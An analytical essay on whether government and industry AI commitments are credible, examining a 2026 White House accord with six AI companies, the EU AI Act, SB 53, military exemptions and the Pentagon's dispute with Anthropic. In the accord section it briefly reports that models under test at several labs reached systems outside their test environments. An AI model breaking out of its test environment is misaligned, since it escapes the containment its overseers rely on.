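Suppose a government has pledged to keep new AI models out of military service until outside testers have approved them, and that it would gain 10 units of money, votes or military advantage by deploying one early. The numbers are invented. If it would lose 30 units when caught and the chance of detection is 20%, its expected loss is 6, so it gains by breaking the pledge. Either raising the chance to 40% or doubling the penalty to 60 would make the expected loss 12, which is more than the gain. If secrecy cuts the chance of detection to 5%, the penalty has to exceed 200 to deter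 a breach.

The gain from breaking a pledge can also change after the signing. If a rival appears close to overtaking, early deployment may be worth 40 units instead of 10. The government would then break the pledge even if detection were certain, because it would accept a loss of 30 to gain 40. A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep in those circumstances. Better verification raises *p*, the chance that a breach is detected, but does not reduce *G*, the gain from it.

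The inequality treats a government as a single calculating actor, but some officials keep promises because they think they should, and a ministry may honour a pledge that the cabinet would happily drop. The inequality is still useful for finding the weak point in a pledge. It also implies, awkwardly, that almost any pledge will hold but make no difference if a government has nothing to gain from breaking it.

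### Why a sovereign has trouble binding itself

A company that breaks a contract can face a court it does not control, but a government often writes and enforces the rules that bind it and can repeal them. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied this problem in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings needed loans, but a king strong enough to enforce other people's contracts was strong enough to ignore his own. The Stuarts extracted forced loans, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his creditors. Lenders responded by lending little or demanding high returns.

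After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained control over taxation and finance, and judges became harder for the Crown to remove. Lenders could expect Parliament, in which they had allies, to resist a default. North and Weingast report that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. They argue that the Crown could borrow more because its power was limited. Later historians have questioned how quickly this worked. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high for decades and moved mainly with wars. Their finding doesn't refute the argument that limits on power make a state's promises more credible, but it seems that new institutions may take a long time to earn trust.

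American AI policy offers a recent example of a state reversing its position. In July 2023, President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety pledges from leading AI companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the administration knew they would not be enough on their own and therefore followed them with an executive order. Trump overrode the order after he took office. He did not need the approval of Congress or a court, because an executive order can bind federal agencies but not the next president.

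It can be reasonable for a commitment to be easy to leave. Voters choose new governments partly to undo the work of old ones, and AI changes every few months, which gives even a sincere government good reasons to revise its rules. Still, a promise that one office-holder can drop alone deserves less trust than one that takes a vote to undo.

### What law adds, and what it may not

Law is the usual way of making exit harder, but legal force varies. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three co-authors proposed three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds its parties. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized a third party to interpret and apply the rule, or to settle disputes about it.

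A commitment can be legally binding, precise or subject to a court's rulings without being all three. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise, but no court could rule on them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Western and Soviet-bloc states agreed on principles of security and human rights, was fairly precise but had no legal force. Dissidents in Eastern Europe still cited it against their governments for years. A pledge without legal force can therefore matter if people can use its wording to hold a government to account.

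A legally binding rule may also have very little effect. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states keep most of their treaty obligations and that lapses come largely from ambiguous wording or lack of capacity. On that view, help and discussion work better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance proves little if treaties require only what states would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's depth as the difference between what it requires and what its parties would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

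If a government promises not to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons on its own, and no general ever wanted that, its perfect compliance is not evidence of restraint. However, it is difficult to measure a promise's depth, meaning how much it changes a government's behaviour, because that requires judging what the government would have done without the promise. A shallow promise may also restrain a government later, if it becomes tempted to do what it ruled out.

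### The six questions

Together, these arguments give six questions to ask of a government's commitment on AI.

1. **Who is obliged?** A promise may put a duty on the government that makes it, on private companies, or on nobody in particular. Abbott and colleagues' dimension of obligation belongs here.
2. **What is covered?** The terms have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell a breach from compliance. Exclusions matter as much as definitions, above all a security exemption, a clause that takes military, defence or national security activity out of a law's scope.
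3. **Who can check?** This question concerns the chance of detection. The answer depends on whether the checker has access, and on who appoints and pays the checker and receives the results.
4. **What does a breach cost?** The cost may be a fine, a lost election or a rival's retaliation, but somebody must be able and willing to impose it.
5. **How easy is exit?** A promise that a president can withdraw by signature is weaker than one that a legislature must repeal or a treaty partner must hear about a year in advance.
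6. **Does conduct change?** The comparison is with what the government or company would otherwise have done, as Downs and colleagues proposed.

A commitment need not do well on all six questions. Arms control treaties have worked without a court because each side could watch the other and retaliate. Failing the last question is harder to make up for, since a rule that changes nothing does not bind, however severe its penalties. The questions also need separate answers for the state and for the companies it deals with, because a government can impose a strict duty on a firm while accepting none itself.

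### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

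The administration had reasons for choosing a pledge over a law. Trump argues that the United States must keep its lead over China and that "Whoever wins AI wins" (Business Standard). Sanger says the accord rests on the same premise as Biden's pledges, that federal rules cannot keep up with new models. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also argued that existing law would punish companies for neglect (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

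The text itself is 308 words long, by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) both quote most of it. The signatories "believe every company is responsible" for developing its technology safely. They also believe that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Each layer has its own verb:

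- "implement robust internal controls" to monitor models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models hacking other systems;
- "empower an internal team" to make sure that those controls work;
- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them;
- "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee all of this and receive the reports.

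The verbs change after the four layers. The companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices. They say it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. In the final sentence, they say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

Newspapers made this sound firmer than it is. The Tribune ran a news agency report saying that the document "mandates" the four layers and that companies "are required" to adopt them. The quoted text does not contain "mandates", and "required" appears only in the closing sentence, where the companies commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required". Trump himself called it "morally binding" and compared the document to a constitution.

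The government accepts no duty in the accord. Every operative verb has the companies as its subject, and none of the four layers concerns the government's own use of AI. Trump's signature makes him something like a witness, and it might even do the companies a favour. Connor Martin observed in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations, 1 October 2026) that the signature could plausibly be read as a signal that federal antitrust enforcers would ignore safety talks between competitors, though he thought it unclear whether Trump intended that.

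The accord sets out what "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models should do, but only six made the closing commitment. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and the leaders of AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

### Measured against CFIUS

Martin is unusually qualified to judge the accord because he was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. CFIUS negotiates agreements with private companies to reduce those risks, and by law the agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He concludes that the accord leaves others to create conditions that meet this standard.

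He begins with its wording. He writes that a government lawyer would replace "believe" and "should" in a CFIUS agreement with "will" or "shall", because nobody could prove a sentence built on the first two false. He finds that "will" occurs only where the companies promise to hold meetings. The closing statement that the companies "are committed" is firmer than this reading suggests, since it describes a present undertaking rather than a belief about what somebody ought to do. But it commits them to the four layers, whose terms are loose.

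An effective agreement has to be specific enough to reduce a risk. The accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure either, as Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, pointed out in Nautilus. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could define safety on their own terms. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the scope and scale of the companies' oversight. Loose wording has some merit in a field where tests go out of date quickly. The promised meetings might eventually produce definitions, but until they do, companies have no written standard to breach.

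An agreement needs a checker to be verifiable and monitorable. The accord's most substantial feature is that it has one, an outside evaluator. With real access, an evaluator could find faults that a company's staff had missed or preferred not to report. However, Business Standard notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company chooses its own evaluator, and the results go to a committee of its board. Companies do not have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, The News International reported. The Commerce Department has an institute that tests AI models, but the accord gives it no role.

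Sanger describes this provision more generously, writing that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with power to raise the alarm, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. The quoted text instead refers to partnership with an "auditor or evaluator", which a company could satisfy with one visit a year. Embedded evaluators were a separate pledge that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had made earlier in September. Nuclear inspectors also work for the agency, not for the plants they visit.

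The gap is widest in enforcement. A company signs a CFIUS agreement because it wants the government to approve a transaction. According to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, CFIUS can make its approval depend on security commitments or recommend that the president block the deal. It can also penalise companies that break these agreements. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent or report unauthorised access to sensitive data, in breach of an agreement connected with its merger with Sprint.

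The White House accord names no consequence for a breach, and the companies received no licence or contract that they would lose by breaching it. It also has no end date, notice period or exit procedure, so a company could leave without taking any formal step. Congress gave CFIUS its powers by statute, whereas a president without an AI statute has less to withhold. He could still attach conditions to federal purchases of AI, which the accord does not do.

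The CFIUS comparison is also limited because it shows how a state binds companies, not how it binds itself. Even an accord rewritten to satisfy Martin completely would give the White House no duty beyond enforcing it.

### The public-promise argument

A voluntary pledge like the accord can acquire some legal force once a company has made it. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explained that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against unfair and deceptive trade practices. If a company publicly commits to something and then fails to do it, the FTC can treat the broken promise as a deception.

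The FTC has for years taken action against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it was no defence that the companies had been free not to make those promises. Under its usual test, set out in a 1983 policy statement, a company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important enough to affect their choices.

Under that test, the accord's closing sentence is the most useful one for the FTC. A company that said it was "committed" to an external audit and never hired an auditor would have trouble defending itself. A company that hired a weak auditor, or kept controls that an expert would not call "robust", could argue that it had done what it promised. The FTC would also have to show that consumers cared about the audit, which might be easier to show for a business buying AI to guard its network than for someone asking a chatbot for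 recipes.

The penalty tends to come late. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement and often settles for an order that forbids repeating it. Violating that order can be expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. In the inequality above, *L* is therefore small for the first breach and potentially very large for the second. Detection is weaker than the penalty, because the FTC would first have to learn about audits that nobody has to publish.

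Whether the FTC would act is a separate question. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm note dated 30 October, describes an FTC investigation into possibly unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. The investigation shows some willingness to use the law, but it does not test the accord because it began before the companies signed. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence task force. He has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. He has also promised to enforce existing law strictly, though a future chairman may have other priorities.

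Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, has little faith in the arrangement. She called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) found the framework in many ways a positive step, though it left questions about the most advanced AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

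The FTC's power over deceptive trade practices covers businesses but not presidents. If the White House abandoned the accord, the FTC could still hold Google to its promises, but nobody could sue Trump for breaking the accord because he made no promises in it.

### Has the accord changed anything?

AI Central claims that every signatory already operates all four layers. If so, the accord is clearly a shallow agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, and full compliance would not show that it had changed what companies do. But the newsletter gives no company-by-company evidence, even though the signatories include Nvidia, best known for its chips, and xAI as well as the leading laboratories. Mehta says more cautiously that the accord builds on measures companies have already taken.

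The answer probably differs between signatories. Amodei and Altman had already promised embedded evaluators, so a commitment to use an external auditor requires less of Anthropic and OpenAI than they had volunteered. For a company with less oversight, an independent board committee could be a real change. According to The Western Journal, Mark Zuckerberg thought it significant that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of review.

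Martin argues that the accord does not change the companies' incentives. Slowing down for safety means moving money, staff and computing power away from the improvements that customers pay for. Anthropic's leaked prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and a company losing that much has strong reasons to keep selling better models. Mehta replies in effect that the companies already have incentives to be careful, since a sceptical public will not use products it distrusts, and that many of their employees are worried about what they see. Both can be right, but if the incentives Mehta describes are strong enough, the companies would have behaved carefully without the accord, which makes it harmless but unnecessary.

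Some companies did become more cautious that autumn. In the same week as the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The accord is supposed to encourage costly decisions like this one, but OpenAI made its decision before the signing, so it cannot be credited to the accord.

A month later, the Baker Botts note still described the accord as lacking any formal enforcement mechanism. The task force was holding its first meeting that week to consider how existing liability law might apply to AI companies. The accord sets no deadline for signatories to hire their auditors or form their committees.

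## Do governments bind themselves, or only companies?

The White House accord placed no duty on the government that arranged it. Legislatures can do better, because a statute can bind a ministry or a police force as well as a company. So far, though, their AI laws mostly bind companies and exempt much of what armies and intelligence agencies do.

### Rules for companies

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices. It also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps select job applicants or assess suspects, and for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

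Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, mainly to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. For the first year, the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

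The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on the same day. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards were late and companies could not follow requirements that nobody had spelled out. Many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. Both were real obstacles, but governments had created at least the second themselves. More than a hundred civil society groups attacked the wider package as a rollback of digital rights when the Commission proposed it. The law tightened the Act in one place,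 adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

The delay also helps governments as users of AI. The high-risk list includes systems for policing, border control and the courts, so a police force with risk-assessment software gained 16 months to comply. But the 2024 text set stricter rules for public authorities than for companies on older systems. A company could keep using a high-risk system already on the market unless someone changed it significantly, while public authorities had to make theirs comply by August 2030.

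California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and then follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, but unlike the FTC, California does not have to show that a broken safety promise misled consumers.

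China regulates AI services by type. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require lawful training data and output consistent with "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Separate rules on services that imitate human companionship took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft regulators published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to step in when a user spoke of suicide. Companies reacted before the start date, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

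In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" uses, meaning those that heavily influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their effects, train the staff who oversee them and give people a way to appeal. If they could not comply, they had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

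| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's two sets of rules | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged? | Developers, sellers and users of AI, including public authorities | Developers of the largest models | Companies and others serving the public | Federal agencies |
| What is covered? | Banned practices, high-risk systems, general-purpose models | Catastrophic risks | Content, data and protection of users | High-impact uses |
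| Who can check? | The Commission and national authorities | State officials, helped by whistleblowers and published frameworks | Government regulators | The agency itself and the budget office |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to 7% of turnover for a banned practice and 3% for most others | Up to $1 million per violation | Warnings, suspension, and fines under other laws | Loss of the system, but no fine |
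| How easy is exit? | Parliament and the member governments must agree; the 2026 delay took eight months | The legislature must vote, or federal law must override it | The issuing ministries can amend the rules | The budget office can issue a new memorandum |
| Does conduct change? | Too early to tell for models; most high-risk duties have not begun | Probably little at firms that already published frameworks | Yes, at least for humanlike agents | Hard to verify from outside |
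| Military, intelligence and police? | Police in part; military and national security uses are outside | Not covered | In-house systems are outside | Federal police are covered; national security systems are outside |

### Where the laws stop

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whoever carries out the work, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency is also outside the Act. The Act also does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

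The word "exclusively" limits the second exclusion. Under the Act's preamble, a system built for an army comes under the Act if a police force or civilian agency later uses it. In practice, somebody has to notice the new use, and if an intelligence agency lends a tool to the police, the regulator may not know that the tool exists.

The EU AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, while an EU institution can be fined at most €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities.

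SB 53 has a less conspicuous exclusion in its definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out the federal government's lawful activity. A developer's framework therefore need not consider what might happen when the military uses its model lawfully. California had little choice, since a US state cannot regulate the military. The state could regulate its own police, but SB 53 covers only developers.

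China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a surveillance system that a police bureau runs for itself. Chinese data protection law does cover state bodies, but when they break it, their superiors or the regulators order them to correct the problem, so one part of the government disciplines another.

The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds governments more firmly than companies. It requires governments to apply its principles to their own public authorities, but for private companies each government may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Article 3, however, limits how far governments bind themselves. It exempts activities that protect national security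 interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions, and it excludes national defence from the convention. Governments must therefore apply the convention to bodies such as tax offices and public hospitals, but they need not apply it to security and defence work, where secrecy makes abuse harder to detect.

### Rules that the rule-maker can waive

Inside the exempt areas, governments often rely on internal policy. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most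 new types before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

President Biden issued a framework for AI in national security agencies in October 2024. It banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required tests and risk assessments for others. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those requirements after finding in writing that they would seriously impede critical operations. Donald Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies three days into his second term.

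M-25-21 also allows waivers, but it requires agencies to report them to the budget office and publish a summary. Unlike with secret waivers, Congress can at least ask about them. Emergency waivers are also defensible, since a commander whose base is under attack should not have to wait for a committee. Their weakness is that the organisation that wants the exception decides whether the emergency is real.

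Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 went further by giving a new internal body the authority to waive non-statutory requirements so that AI could be fielded faster. It also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for buying AI. The facts about that clause and its consequences come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes the heading of the relevant part of the memorandum, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

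### Do governments keep their own rules?

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, first circulated in 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University examined two executive orders and a statute that told federal agencies what to do about AI. They listed 45 requirements, searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out each one, and could verify fewer than 40%. Nearly half the agencies they checked, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published the required inventory of their AI uses.

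An agency may meet a requirement and publish nothing, which to outsiders looks the same as not meeting it. Lawrence and colleagues blamed weak capacity more than bad faith, much as Abram and Antonia Chayes did for lapses in treaty compliance. A government that lacks capacity may still be engaged in washing, but the remedy is then funding rather than exposure.

Later audits found progress but similar gaps. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed their AI uses, but only five had given complete information about each. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded in January 2025 that the department had issued guidance and appointed a chief AI officer but still lacked the governance to ensure appropriate use. Agencies also had more AI to oversee. In *Generative AI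 Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the GAO counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before.

Britain requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions about the public. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

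These audits cover inventories and paperwork, the easiest obligations to check. In the most revealing review of 2026, a court examined whether the Pentagon had followed its own procedures when an AI supplier refused a contract term.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The Pentagon gave it top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual terms for this work, such as by permitting offensive cyber operations, but kept two prohibitions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

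In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses". After months of emails and draft contracts, Hegseth told Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 that the company had three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to serve national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws previously used mainly against suppliers with foreign ties.

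#### The government's case

The Pentagon's basic objection was to a supplier deciding what the military could do. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting but said that other vendors would never hold a veto. In a statement carried by WFMD, spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument is that the law already protects the public, and that elected leaders and their appointees should apply it.

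The department also claimed an operational danger. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war. He cited an executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which news reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed in a December meeting that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military cannot depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

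#### The company's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A search that an analyst could lawfully make about one person is different when a machine runs it on everyone. The company said it had never objected to particular military operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

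Anthropic also denied that it could interfere. The limits were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. It could not see the military's prompts, or change or switch off a deployed model. This answered the fear of sabotage but weakened the limits. In terms of the enforcement inequality, Anthropic had little chance of detecting a breach, so the limits would have depended largely on the customer's honesty or on leaks.

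#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because different courts review the two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most claims on 27 August. The law before her, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had dropped its claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government still argued that Anthropic had lost its trust by making hostile statements to the press. But the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech and granted a permanent injunction. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

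Lin's order also examines whether the Pentagon followed the required procedures. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered. The Pentagon conceded other procedural errors, and all its records supporting the designation, except one vendor's report, dated from after Hegseth had announced the result.

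The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". It found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not the company's views. It also held that the lack of advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic had later replied without changing the secretary's mind.

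Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law targets deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. In her view, the ruling means the next supplier must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in its critical analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asked whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a risk.

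The designation under the 2018 law therefore stands, and the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, denying that the case raises broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

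Also on 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

#### Who was washing?

If the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance nor fully autonomous weapons, a clause ruling them out would seem to have restricted it little. Unlike Parnell's assurance, the clause would have been binding, so the department's refusal is some evidence that it wanted to stay free to change its mind. It is weaker evidence than critics suppose, because a supplier might read "mass surveillance" to include searches that the department considers ordinary and lawful. Michael's account of the proposed telephone calls, if accurate, would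 explain why officials cared who interpreted the words. The parties could have let an outsider they both trusted interpret them, though the court record does not show that either proposed this.

Critics also argue more broadly that the administration punished safety itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion* presents the dispute as an example of an authoritarian technique in which a government calls protections ideological until they become too difficult to keep. The larger effect may be on competitors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei, an interested party, told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater", in effect accusing OpenAI of cosmetic safety-washing. The same article notes that Anthropic quietly scrapped binding commitments in its main safety policy during the clash. Meanwhile, the military kept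 using Claude and relied on it heavily to choose targets in Iran, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

### The defence of exemptions

Governments give three main reasons for keeping security agencies out of AI laws. The most familiar is secrecy, since an army that published which models it used and how it had tested them would help its enemies evade or deceive them. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a poor one for refusing inspection. Under the AI Act, police and border agencies register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that only regulators can read. A parliament could ask its intelligence services to register their systems in a similar way, with access limited to cleared inspectors.

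Another argument is that other bodies of law already apply. According to the AI Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU lawmakers had limited choice. International humanitarian law protects civilians from attack whatever weapon an army uses. Human rights courts can also review what intelligence agencies do. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy.

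These laws mean that exempt agencies do not operate in a legal vacuum, but they are a weaker answer to Amodei's argument that AI makes lawful searches possible on a scale that lawmakers never considered. Enforcing them also depends on somebody knowing about a violation. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it had intercepted, or certainly would intercept, their communications.

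The last defence is oversight by courts and parliaments, and the Anthropic case is unusually good evidence about it. A court constrained the government when a judge rejected a national security decision and blocked its enforcement, and the Pentagon obeyed her preliminary order for more than five months. But under the 2018 law, the appeals court resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

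Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because neither case raised that question. The courts reviewed the government's treatment of a supplier, which could sue because it knew how it had been treated. Congress learned less than the supplier did. Hegseth notified the relevant committees, as section 3252 requires, but Lin found that his letters also did not describe the less intrusive measures he had considered.

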